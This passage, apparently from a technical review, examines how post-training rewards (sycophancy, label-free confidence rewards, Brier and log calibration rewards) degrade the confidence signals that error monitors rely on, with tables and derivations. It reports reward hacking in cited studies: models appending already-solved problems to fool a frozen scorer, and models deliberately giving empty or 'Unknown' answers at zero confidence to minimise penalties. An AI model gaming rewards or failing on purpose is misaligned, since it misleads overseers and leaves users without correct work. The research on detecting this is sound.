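This null result doesn't show that such rewards are harmless. Before training, the model corrected the user in two of three sampled conversations, and Sahoo suggests that 750 training steps were too few to change this behavior. Sahoo also estimates that reliably detecting a change of 0.006 in ECE would take 5,000 to 10,000 test questions. The results cover accuracy and calibration error but not AUROC, so they don't show whether the ranking changed.

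Sahoo then fitted matrix scaling on 200 of the questions and tested it on the other 800. The ECE fell from 0.101 to 0.060 for the original model and from 0.107 to 0.042 for the sycophantic one, whose accuracy also rose from 54.3% to 57.3%. The control's ECE after correction was 0.037, and Sahoo reads the gap of 0.005 between it and the sycophantic model as damage that the correction couldn't undo. That reading is hard to accept, because the original model had no sycophancy training and still had the largest error after correction. The gap is also smaller than the noise, since the sycophantic model's corrected ECE was between 0.064 and 0.066 with 300 to 500 calibration questions instead of 200. With only 50 questions to fit 20 parameters, it was 0.077, so a small labelled sample removes much less of the error.

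### Can a model be both accurate and calibrated?

Xiao and colleagues ask whether repairing calibration has to reduce accuracy. They define a critical threshold as the highest accuracy a model can have with an ECE of exactly zero. A model below the threshold is in the "calibratable" regime, where it could reach zero ECE without losing accuracy. A model above it is in the "non-calibratable" regime, where some miscalibration is unavoidable. For example, if the threshold were 60%, a model with 80% accuracy could not be perfectly calibrated without becoming less accurate.

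The second half follows from the definition, because if a perfectly calibrated model with 80% accuracy existed, the threshold would be at least 80%. It applies only to the probabilities that a network learns to produce. A correction added after training can always reach zero ECE by giving every chosen answer the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy. A monitor then can't use confidence to rank answers, so zero ECE is the wrong goal for a monitor in either regime. Xiao and colleagues saw something similar when training on calibration error alone pushed a model towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and 25% accuracy on four-option questions.

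Their practical results are more useful than the theory. They compared temperature scaling with two kinds of fine-tuning on their four poorly calibrated models. The first kind trains only on the letter of the right answer. The second also trains on the text of the question, and adds a penalty that pulls confidence towards the accuracy of answers with similar confidence. All the methods used 3,000 questions from three datasets. Averaged over the four models, the results were:

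| Method | ECE, same datasets | ECE, new dataset | Accuracy, same datasets | Accuracy, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.174 | 0.118 | 57.8% | 68.1% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.080 | 0.076 | 57.8% | 68.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the answer | 0.045 | 0.042 | 60.0% | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuning on question and answer, with penalty | 0.083 | 0.075 | 77.9% | 72.2% |

One fitted number removed more than half of the calibration error on familiar questions and about a third on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used in the fitting. For one model, Olmo 2, it removed only an eighth of the error on ARC-Challenge. A correction therefore has to be checked on the kind of questions the monitor will be used on. Fine-tuning on the answer reduced the error more on both sets, but Xiao and colleagues don't report AUROC, so it isn't clear whether it also improved the ranking, as Xie and colleagues'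 supervised training did.

All these methods need labelled answers. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, avoid this by using one of the model's confidence signals to correct another. While the model is in use, their method makes small weight updates that move its stated confidence in an answer closer to its self-evaluation of that answer, measured against rival answers. On Llama 3.2-3B, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.170 to 0.050. But they chose their four small models because self-evaluation was already the better calibrated signal in each. If training has damaged both signals, the method has no reliable signal to correct towards.

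### Training for varied answers

Recalibration can't help semantic entropy catch wrong answers that a model repeats every time, because they score zero just as repeated right answers do. Li and colleagues tried to make the model's wrong answers vary more. In their supervised version, each training question came with several right answers with the same meaning but different wording. In their DPO version, the model learned to prefer a list of varied wordings over a list of near-identical ones.

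Neither version of the training rewards varied meanings, yet the meanings of wrong answers spread out more than those of right ones. On SQuAD, with a threshold that let 80% of right answers through, the supervised version cut the share of wrong answers that got through from 30.3% to 22.4%. Sampling at a higher temperature without the training did not work as well.

Doing both kinds of training, one after the other, raised the AUROC for all three models on all three datasets, from 0.712 to 0.761 on average. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a single answer per question reached 0.736, so about half of the gain came from fine-tuning itself. The largest improvement was for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, from 0.732 to 0.839.

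That same model's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 58.8% to 52.8%, so the higher AUROC partly describes a monitor that has more errors to catch. DPO alone kept accuracy at 58.8% and reached an AUROC of 0.807. Assuming two bell curves of equal width, as in the hospital example, and a threshold that flags 20% of right answers, the three versions of the model compare as follows:

| Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA | Answers sent for review | Error rate among the rest |
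|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 33% | 30% |
| Supervised training, then DPO | 44% | 24% |
| DPO only | 39% | 23% |

The DPO-only version is better to deploy here than the version with the highest AUROC, because it gives a slightly lower error rate among unchecked answers and requires less reviewing.

Li and colleagues also found that a fine-tuned model's semantic entropy could predict errors in the original model's answers. A developer could therefore answer with the original model and use the fine-tuned copy only as a monitor, which avoids the loss of accuracy but requires running two models. The approach suits questions with one right answer. Some questions in NQ-Open have several, and variation among right answers can look like uncertainty and cause false alarms.

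### How to notice a loss

None of these repairs helps if nobody sees the damage. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* blames the decline of calibration in post-training on the fact that developers generally don't measure it. Measuring discrimination takes more data than one might expect. Suppose the hospital checks 500 answers, finds 50 errors, and calculates an AUROC of 0.80. A standard approximation by Hanley and McNeil gives the standard error of an AUROC of $A$ with $n_e$ errors and $n_c$ correct answers:

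$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{A(1-A)+(n_e-1)\big(\tfrac{A}{2-A}-A^2\big)+(n_c-1)\big(\tfrac{2A^2}{1+A}-A^2\big)}{n_e\,n_c}$$

The standard error here is about 0.04, so the true value could plausibly be between 0.72 and 0.88, and a fall of 0.02 would be too small to detect. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of wrong answers. Adding 50 wrong answers lowers the standard error to 0.028, while adding 450 right ones barely changes it.

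The next table shows how much data it takes to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.80, using a 5% significance test, an error rate of 10% and fresh questions at each checkpoint (a saved version of the model):

| Fall in AUROC | Errors at each checkpoint | Answers at each checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 130 | 1,300 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 0.02 | 3,000 | 30,000 |

By this standard, DPO's loss on GSM8K in Xie and colleagues' comparison is real, because the fall of 0.144 on the test's 1,319 questions is more than three times its standard error. Testing both checkpoints on the same questions means fewer are needed, since an unusually hard or easy question affects both results. Resampling the questions many times and recalculating the difference each time gives a confidence interval for the change.

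At each checkpoint, a developer should record the AUROC with its interval, and the share of errors among the least confident 20% of answers, or whatever share reviewers can handle. The ECE is worth recording before and after fitting a new temperature on a separate set of labelled answers. If refitting removes most of the ECE and the AUROC has held up, the monitor only needs a new scale. Two counts can also give early warning: how many answers share the highest possible score and, for semantic entropy, how many of the unanimous answers are wrong.

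The test questions should come from real use and include kinds that the training didn't cover. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports results for three models after RLVR that rewarded only correctness. On HotpotQA, the training dataset, ECE improved by 5% relative to its starting value and AUROC by 6%. On three other datasets, ECE got 9% worse, while AUROC fell by less than 1%. A developer who tested only on HotpotQA would have missed the shift in scale on other questions and kept the old threshold.

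The answers need fresh labels at every checkpoint, because training changes which questions the model gets wrong. If training fixes the easy mistakes, the remaining ones may be harder to detect, and the AUROC can fall even though the model judges any given answer as well as before. For self-evaluation, a developer can check this by keeping a fixed set of old answers, already marked right or wrong, and having each new checkpoint score them. If the AUROC falls only on the new answers, the errors have changed. If it also falls on the old ones, the model has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

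## What happens when confidence itself is the reward?

Ordinary RLVR changes a model's confidence as a side effect, while label-free training, also called unsupervised RLVR, changes it on purpose. The developer has questions but no answer key, and rewards the model for being sure of what it writes. This avoids the need to write and check reference answers, which gets harder as models approach expert level. It is also the most direct test of an uncertainty-based monitor, because the reward is the same number that the monitor uses. Rewards that compare a stated confidence with the right answer penalize confident errors, but label-free training does not.

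### The rewards

RENT, a method from Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewards a response with the negative of its average token entropy:

$$r(y)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_t$$

Intuitor, from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, uses self-certainty instead and leaves the rest of GRPO alone.

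RENT and Intuitor can score a single response. Majority-vote rewards need several. The model answers a question $N$ times, and each response earns 1 if its final answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. EMPO (entropy-minimized policy optimization), from Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, is a softer version of the same idea. It groups $G$ responses by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and pays each response the share of the sample that agrees with it:

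$$r(y)=\frac{|C(y)|}{G}$$

A response falls in group $c$ with probability $P(c)$ and then receives a reward of about $P(c)$, so the average reward is about $\sum_c P(c)^2$. With two answers at 55% and 45%, the average is about 0.505. It reaches 1 only when every response means the same thing, which is also when semantic entropy is zero.

Zhang and colleagues saw that this could make a model overconfident, so EMPO skips questions whose semantic entropy is already very low (and those where it is very high). The lower limit may have little effect. Their mathematics runs use groups of seven responses, so the smallest entropy above zero is 0.59 bits, which occurs when six responses agree and one differs. A limit below 0.59 bits removes only unanimous groups, which have no effect on GRPO training anyway.

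### Early gains

These rewards make models more accurate, at least for a while. The table compares them with GRPO training on correct answers when an experiment included both.

| Reward | Model and test | Before | After | GRPO with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| Majority vote | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 54.4% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
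| Semantic groups (EMPO) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five mathematics tests | 30.7% | 48.1% | 46.8% |
| Semantic groups (EMPO) | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 32.1% | 50.1% | 54.5% |
| Token entropy (RENT) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 76.2% | 82.3% | – |

Intuitor also carried over to programming better than GRPO. After training on mathematics alone, the 3B model's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 9.3% to 15.3% with Intuitor but fell to 8.5% with GRPO.

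Some of the improvement comes from learning to put answers in the required format. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested this with a reward for correct formatting alone. It took the same 7B model to 77.4% on MATH500, so most of RENT's gain there came from something other than formatting. But they trained on the test questions (without the answers) for every benchmark except GSM8K. On GSM8K, RENT clearly beat the format reward for one of six models, Mistral-7B, and was within a point of it for the other five. EMPO's gain on MMLU-Pro also looks smaller given that the untrained model reached 46.8% with five worked examples in the prompt.

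Zhang and colleagues found a further sign that training mostly brings out what a model can already do. They counted a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts was right. The trained models solved more problems when $k$ was small, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original model caught up and sometimes overtook them.

### Sharpening

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) explains both the gains and the danger with a theorem about sharpening. Under a majority-vote reward with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy has the same form as in RLHF, with a reward gap of 1 between the majority answer and any other. The odds of the majority answer therefore grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not it is right. If the majority answer stays the same and each round of training starts from the result of the last, the odds grow by this factor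 every round, and the total probability $p$ of all responses that end in the majority answer approaches 1.

Suppose a model answers question A rightly 90% of the time. On question B it gives one wrong answer 55% of the time and the right answer 45% of the time. With $\beta=1$, each full update multiplies the odds by 2.72:

| Full updates | Agreement on A (right) | Agreement on B (wrong) | Ten samples all agree on A | Ten samples all agree on B |
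|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 55% | 35% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 96% | 77% | 67% | 7% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 90% | 86% | 35% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 98.5% | 98% | 86% |
| In the limit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At first, a threshold of 75% flags B and releases A. After one update, it releases both. Someone who knew the exact probabilities could still rank A above B for a long time, because both odds grow by the same factor. But a monitor has to estimate agreement from a few samples, and after four updates, ten samples will usually be unanimous on both questions. In the limit, both probabilities equal 1, so no recalibration can restore the ranking.

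Accuracy can rise throughout sharpening. If nine questions in ten are like A and one is like B, the original model is right 85.5% of the time and the fully sharpened one 90%, the same as a majority vote over the original model's answers. The fully sharpened model always gives the majority answer, so a monitor can no longer use disagreement among its answers to tell which votes were close. The accuracy gains in the earlier table are therefore compatible with a large loss of information for a monitor.

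The theorem's conclusion is slightly stronger than its assumptions support. It assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises at every step, but that probability could still level off below 1. The stated speed of convergence also assumes the ideal update, while real training steps go only part of the way. The argument also moves the reference model along with the policy. In the standard objective, the penalty always refers to the original model, so the odds can grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ only once, and training in the example would stop at the second row. This limit matters less in practice because developers use a much smaller $\beta$. At a typical value of 0.005, the factor is $e^{200}$.

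He and colleagues tested whether this happens on single questions by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with the average log-probability of the response as the reward. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

### Rise and fall

Training on many questions at once adds a second problem. He and colleagues trained the same small model on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 math problems, once with the majority-vote reward and once with a reward for correct answers. For a while the two runs did about equally well on three competition tests, with the majority-vote run sometimes ahead. Then the majority-vote run's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

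They repeated this with five rewards and tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples for each. Performance eventually got worse with nearly every setting. Combining the most stable choices only postponed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response, which falls with length, made the responses shorter. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, since a model assigns high probability to the next word when it repeats itself. With self-certainty and majority voting, performance declined more slowly and did not collapse within one pass. A developer who watches only the reward would miss all of these failures.

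In experiments by He and colleagues, the time of collapse depended on both engineering choices and the model's prior, meaning how well its initial confidence matches correctness, although their abstract says it depends on the prior "rather than engineering choices". Smaller batches and more samples per question made models collapse sooner, but the order in which different models collapsed stayed about the same. With fast settings, seven models from three families lasted between 14 and 195 steps. Those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary RLVR, so He and colleagues propose the time to collapse as a low-compute test of which model to train. They say the test needs no correct answers, but they define collapse as the point where the majority-vote reward matches the true reward less than 1% of the time, which nobody can calculate without the correct answers.

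### Why small sets of questions escape

Training stability depended on the number of questions. When He and colleagues trained on random subsets of DAPO-17k for 600 steps each, runs with 32 or 128 questions stayed stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. The results for 32 and for 512 questions each held across three random seeds. Training directly on the 40 problems of the AMC 2023 competition, a form of test-time training, was also stable and improved accuracy on those problems and on AIME 2024.

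Their explanation is that a model can become surer about a few questions through small, local changes. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 questions had a KL divergence of only 0.057 from the original on its training questions, and the one trained on 512 had about twice that. The explanation fits the pattern but doesn't show why a larger set should pull all the answers in a bad direction.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mechanism. Questions share parameters, and some parameters move all answers the same way, such as a preference for a particular number or for short answers. In a simplified model, every question has two possible answers, + and −, and question $i$ has a logit

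$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that question alone, $v$ is shared by all, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly $v$ affects each question. Let $F(z)$ be the average push that the majority-vote reward gives a question. With three samples per question and a probability $p$ of answering +, it is $p(1-p)(2p-1)$, which always points towards the answer the model already prefers. Training on $N$ questions with step size $\eta$ then gives

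$$\dot z_i=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all questions. The first term is the sharpening of one question, and it gets slower as the training set grows, because each question comes up less often. The second comes from the shared parameter, which every question pushes on, so it doesn't shrink with $N$.

If half the questions lean towards + and half towards −, their pushes on $v$ cancel. If chance then shifts every question slightly towards +, the questions that lean towards + become more confident and the others less so. While $p$ is between 21% and 79%, $F$ grows with confidence, so the questions that lean towards + push harder on $v$ and the shift grows. Outside that range, $F$ shrinks as confidence rises, and the shift dies out. Question B from the example, at 55%, is in the unstable range, and question A, at 90%,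 is outside it.

Collapse is thus a race. If the questions sharpen quickly enough, they leave the unstable range before the tilt can change any answers. If there are too many questions, the tilt has time to win, and the model ends up giving the same answer to everything. Ding estimates the critical number of questions as

$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big(F^*/F(a)\big)}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial tilt, $a$ is the initial confidence expressed as a logit, and $F^*$ is the largest value that $F$ can take. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the critical number to about a quarter. In simulations with $\lambda=0.1$ and an initial confidence of 62%, the change came at about 536 questions. That is close to the 512 in the language-model experiments, but only by coincidence, since Ding chose the value of $\lambda$.

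Ding also tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained to say which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. A version built so that no parameter could push all answers the same way never collapsed. When Ding added a shared parameter of adjustable strength, collapse returned, and at high strength almost every run collapsed. This is good evidence that shared parameters cause the collapse in this network. Measurements of the untrained network correctly predicted whether it would collapse in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. No one has yet measured how strongly shared parameters push answers the same way in a language model.

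A natural safeguard is to reward variety across questions, so that the model can't give the same answer to everything. This worked in the simplified model. In the Transformer, it kept the answers balanced between + and −, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on another pattern unrelated to the task. Its answers were confident and varied, so a check for repeated answers would have missed the failure.

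### Stable training with a useless signal

Confidence can stop tracking errors even when the model avoids collapse. In Ding's simulations, the initial majority was right on 80% of questions. Below the critical number, accuracy stayed near its starting level while the reward rose towards 1. The model therefore ended with full agreement on its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

He et al. tested an extreme case by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the majority-vote reward on 32 problems where it usually agreed on a wrong answer. The majority answer was right on one or two problems in the first steps and on none after 100 steps, when agreement was still converging. By their criteria the run was a success, because training stayed stable and accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved. On those 32 problems, though, an agreement monitor would have released every error, and the errors would have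 looked like the model's most confident answers.

This is a reason to be careful with test-time training, which He and colleagues call a safe application. It trains on the questions that users want answered, so it removes disagreement between samples where a monitor would need it. If the developer records their agreement before training starts, the monitor can use that record instead.

### Shorter programs, higher confidence

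Majority voting is hard to apply to programming because two correct programs can look quite different, whereas answers in mathematics are short and easy to compare. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 6,753 programming problems. Four runs each used a different confidence reward: self-certainty, token entropy, the average log-probability of the response (which they call trajectory entropy), or the gap between the two most likely tokens. A fifth run used GRPO with test cases.

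| | Early in training | Four confidence rewards, step 100 | GRPO, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Trajectory entropy | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6–36.2 | 24.5 |
| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2–5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

The GRPO column shows that reinforcement learning by itself didn't cause the change. A threshold set on the original model's self-certainty would have needed only a small adjustment after GRPO, whereas after training on confidence, even a poor answer could score far above the original model's range.

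All four rewards are averages per token, so a short response has no built-in advantage. Responses probably shrink because long reasoning contains many points where the next word is uncertain, and dropping those passages raises the average. The fall in reasoning words is consistent with this. But in longer runs with three of the four rewards, responses ended up near the limit of 8,192 tokens, with almost no entropy. An alarm based on length would have to detect both unusually short and unusually long responses.

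Accuracy rose and then fell here too. With the token-entropy reward, the LiveCodeBench score peaked at 16.6% at step 30. With self-certainty, it had dropped to 9.3% by step 200. For comparison, GRPO scored 15.4% at step 100. The same kind of shrinkage appeared in a 7-billion-parameter coding model and, less evenly, in a 4-billion-parameter one. Training directly on 279 test problems slowed the decline but did not stop it.

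Switching to correct rewards can repair some of this damage. After 50 steps of self-certainty training, 40 steps of GRPO brought the model's accuracy to 15.1%, about as good as GRPO from scratch. When the switch came after 105 steps of self-certainty training, accuracy reached only 12.0%. Models trained on token entropy recovered better, reaching 14.8% even from step 105. A model can regain accuracy, which is all these figures measure, without its confidence becoming informative again.

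### Frozen and updating scorers

When confidence is the reward, the scorer can be a frozen copy of the original model or the model in training, which changes with every update. Zhao and colleagues compared the two using self-certainty as the reward. With the frozen scorer, the model learned at around step 100 to add a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. The frozen copy gave that text very high confidence, so the reward went up, while responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen with the updating scorer.

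A separate verifier, whose weights are also fixed, is vulnerable to the same trick if a developer uses its score as a reward. It is less vulnerable as a monitor that plays no part in training, because training then doesn't push the model to write text that the verifier scores highly.

An updating scorer does not always prevent this kind of exploitation, although Zhao and colleagues conclude that it does. In their own experiments, a 7B model trained with the original settings and an updating scorer began solving unrelated problems after the given one. It did this more as training progressed, and training collapsed. A simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more samples fixed this. Runs by He and colleagues and in the code study also went wrong with updating scorers. Intuitor's main runs on the 1.5B and 3B models lasted only 58 steps, which may be too few for the failure to appear.

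### Does the signal still find errors?

Most of this research measures accuracy but not the signal's AUROC. The main results of He and colleagues, for example, cover only accuracy, reward and entropy. Prabhudesai and colleagues show that average confidence and accuracy rise together during training, and Zhang and colleagues show that average accuracy rises as semantic entropy falls. In the example with nine questions like A and one like B, average agreement and accuracy also rise together, but agreement stops distinguishing A from B.

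Two studies did test the ranking, and they disagree. Zhao and colleagues compared the self-certainty of right and wrong answers on MATH500 with a Mann–Whitney test, which asks whether one group tends to score higher than the other. Intuitor's model separated them better than GRPO's did, even though its confidence was higher overall. Jin, Zhao and colleagues ran the same test on LiveCodeBench at step 105 and reported the rank-biserial correlation, which is AUROC on another scale:

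$$r=2\cdot\text{AUROC}-1$$

All four confidence measures separated right programs from wrong ones less well in the model trained on self-certainty than in the GRPO model. Separation was also weaker in the models trained on the other three confidence rewards than in the GRPO model.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues attribute the loss to a uniform rise in confidence. But a uniform rise would leave $r$ unchanged, so the drop in $r$ means that confidence rose more for wrong programs than for right ones, and at least part of the signal was lost.

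The two results could both be right. Intuitor's runs were short and had a KL penalty, while the code runs were longer and had none. The ranking may improve early on, as accuracy does, and then decline. But the tasks and starting models also differed. Measuring AUROC at regular steps through a single run would settle the question, but no one has published those measurements.

Rewarding self-evaluation might do less harm, because the model has to judge its answer rather than just be confident in it. He et al. tried this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, where solutions are hard to find but easy to check with arithmetic. Two small Qwen3 models wrote solutions and then judged them, earning the reward for a verdict of "correct". Both became more accurate than with an entropy reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less reliable as the models found wrong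 solutions that passed their own checks. The verdicts then recovered and stayed right more than half the time.

The recovery doesn't prove that the models became better judges. If a model approved every solution, its verdicts would be right as often as its solutions were, and the solutions were improving throughout. The AUROC of the verdicts, or the share of wrong solutions that the model approved, would distinguish better judgment from indiscriminate approval.

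## Can a reward make honest confidence the best policy?

Label-free rewards increase with a model's confidence, whether or not it is right. A developer who has an answer key can instead ask the model to write its confidence beside each answer, and reward it according to how well that number fits the result. Whether this encourages honesty depends on the formula. If the model gains its stated confidence when it is right and loses it when it is wrong, a model that is 60% sure gets the highest expected reward by writing 100%, as it would under PPO-C's linear bonus.

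### Why the Brier score is proper, and why it fails alone

The Brier score fixes this by squaring the gap between the confidence $c$ and the outcome. The penalty is $(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $c^2$ for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The second term doesn't contain $c$, and the first is zero only when $c=p$. A model that is 60% sure now does best by writing 0.6, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score, which gives $\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, is also proper. *Rewarding Doubt*, a training method from 2025, uses a clipped version of this score.

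Glenn Brier proposed the score in 1950 for weather forecasts, where the forecaster can't change the outcome. A language model chooses its own answer, so it can change $p$ and can shrink the leftover term $p(1-p)$ by giving a worse answer. An honest model that is 60% sure has an expected penalty of 0.24, while a model that writes nonsense and gives it a confidence of 0 has an expected penalty of 0.

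Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) saw this loophole exploited in *Beyond Binary Rewards* when they took a Qwen2.5-7B model already trained for correct answers and continued training it with the Brier penalty alone. The model learned to write empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, got near-zero accuracy from a smaller Qwen model on four datasets, both with the Brier score and with the logarithmic score. The model in *Confidence Before Answering* that gave a confidence of 0.003 and asked for more context had learned a similar strategy.

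### Paying for right answers as well

The remedy that Damani and colleagues propose is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). It adds one point for a right answer, so the reward is $1-(1-c)^2$ if the answer is right and $-c^2$ if it is wrong. An honest model then expects

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

This rises with $p$, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and then report its true probability.

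Their proof covers other scoring rules too. Suppose a right answer earns $\lambda$ points and the penalty is $S(c,1)$ for a right answer and $S(c,0)$ for a wrong one, for any proper rule $S$. The best expected reward at probability $p$ is

$$W(p)=\lambda p-pS(p,1)-(1-p)S(p,0)$$

The slope of $W$ is $W'(p)=\lambda-S(p,1)+S(p,0)$, because a small change in $c$ makes no difference at the optimum. (The last line of the published proof leaves out $\lambda$, but the final condition is correct.) Trying harder always raises the expected reward as long as $S(p,1)-S(p,0)$ never exceeds $\lambda$. For the Brier score this difference is $1-2p$, which is at most 1, so one point per right answer is just enough. For the logarithmic score it is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no fixed number of points is enough.

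Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model had something to be unsure about. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence. They compared it with a model that they had trained for correctness only (RLVR), using several ways of getting a confidence from the latter:

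| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, six other datasets | AUROC, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, token probability of the answer | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLVR, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

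RLCR turned a stated confidence that was no better than guessing into a usable signal, while lowering accuracy by about one point. On HotpotQA, however, the token probabilities in the third row have the best AUROC in the table, although Damani and colleagues say they perform poorly. Their ECE is high, but recalibration would have lowered it without any new training. On familiar questions, RLCR therefore mainly helps people who don't have access to token probabilities. On the six other datasets, RLCR ranks answers better than any other method they tried.

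The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE only to 0.09 and shortened its responses from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the RLVR model for an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Gains in ranking were smaller for two other models on HotpotQA. OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B both had an AUROC of 0.58 after RLCR, compared with 0.51 and 0.53 after RLVR.

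### How heavy can the penalty be?

A developer who cares a lot about calibration might give the Brier penalty a weight $k$ above 1. An honest model then expects

$$p-kp(1-p)$$

while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 is always worth 0.

| Chance of being right | Honest attempt, $k=1$ | Honest attempt, $k=2$ | Deliberately wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0 |
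| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0 |

With $k=2$, a model that has a 30% chance of being right does better to fail on purpose. The same is true whenever its chance of being right, $p$, is below $1-1/k$, which is one half for $k=2$. When $k\le 1$, failing on purpose is never better.

Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and they work out which rewards rule it out. Suppose a right answer given with confidence $c$ earns $f(c)$ and a wrong one earns $g(c)$. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected reward is $pf(c)+(1-p)g(c)$. For honesty to be the best policy, this must have zero slope at $c=p$, so $pf'(p)=-(1-p)g'(p)$. The gain from slightly more confidence when the model is right and the loss when it is wrong must therefore be in the ratio $(1-p):p$. The reward $f$ must also never fall as confidence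 rises, and $g$ must never rise. Finally, the model must not be able to gain by making less effort and being right less often. The best expected reward changes with $p$ at the rate $f(p)-g(p)$, which is smallest at the lowest confidence, so it's enough that a right answer given with almost no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. For the weighted Brier reward these two values are $1-k$ and 0.

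They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics and reading questions. Their version of modified HotpotQA removes two passages from each question, and a question is easy if both relevant passages are still there and hard if neither is. These are the accuracies after training:

| Questions | Correctness only | $k=1$ | $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath, easy | 53% | 51% | 0% |
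| DeepMath, hard | 42% | 40% | 0% |
| Modified HotpotQA, easy | 63% | 63% | 53% |
| Modified HotpotQA, hard | 21% | 20% | 10% |
| BigMath, easy | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| BigMath, hard | 32% | 31% | 32% |

With $k=2$ the model gave up on DeepMath completely. On modified HotpotQA it gave up more often on hard questions, losing more than half of its right answers on those and about a sixth on easy ones. For some of the questions it gave up on, it answered only "Unknown", with a confidence of 0.

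It is unclear why the model didn't also fail hard questions on BigMath, where it had the same incentive. Low initial accuracy can't fully explain the difference, because the model started low on both datasets, at 16% on DeepMath and 25% on BigMath. One possibility is that a model has to tell hard questions from easy ones before it can fail selectively. Missing passages are easy to notice, but a hard mathematics problem may look like any other. A model that can't tell them apart has to either try on every question or give up on every question, and with $k=2$ giving up earns more reward only while overall accuracy is below 50%. Correctness training raised accuracy to 67% on BigMath but only to 42% on DeepMath. Tan and colleagues leave when hacking occurs to future work.

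The logarithmic score is equally unpredictable. When Damani and colleagues had a model guess the next draw from an unknown distribution in a toy task, it always abstained with the logarithmic score but reached 34.4% accuracy with the Brier score. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version behaved normally, with 59.5% accuracy. Tan and colleagues made the logarithmic score safe by giving it a weight of $1/\ln 202$, about 0.19. With that weight, hacking increases the reward only at confidences below 1 in 203, which a developer can rule out by setting a minimum confidence.

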